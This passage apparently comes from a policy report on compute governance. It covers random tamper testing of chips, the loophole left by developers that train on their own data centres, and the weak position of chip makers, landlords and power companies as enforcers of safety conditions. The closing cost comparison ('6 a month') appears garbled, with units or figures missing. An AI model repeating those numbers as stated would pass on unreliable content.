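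Even a good design would need protection during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing about one in a thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, these tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. Governments would also have to keep a register of large stocks of chips made without the controls, or developers could use those chips to avoid the limits.

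### Developers that own their data centres

Google and SpaceX train models on their own machines, so no outside provider can impose safety conditions on that training through a supply contract. Heim and colleagues argue that regulation should cover such internal use, so that a company can't avoid the rules by acting as its own provider. The EU and California laws already apply to developers whether they own or rent their machines.

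A developer that rents most of its compute may still own enough to avoid a provider's condition. If a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, as assumed earlier, 20,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days at full speed. Those chips would provide less than 2% of the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025. A limit on training runs in Anthropic's compute contracts would therefore do little if the company owned that many chips.

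Such a developer still has suppliers, but they are poorly placed to enforce safety conditions. A chip maker has little control over its chips once it sells them. A landlord or power company could shut down a whole site but probably knows even less than a cloud company about what runs there. Anthropic will rely more on these suppliers under its Anthropic Direct plan.

Strict conditions could also encourage developers to buy their own machines. If every provider required testing that cost a developer 6 a month, the developer would save money by owning its cluster if that cost less than 6 a month more than the rent.
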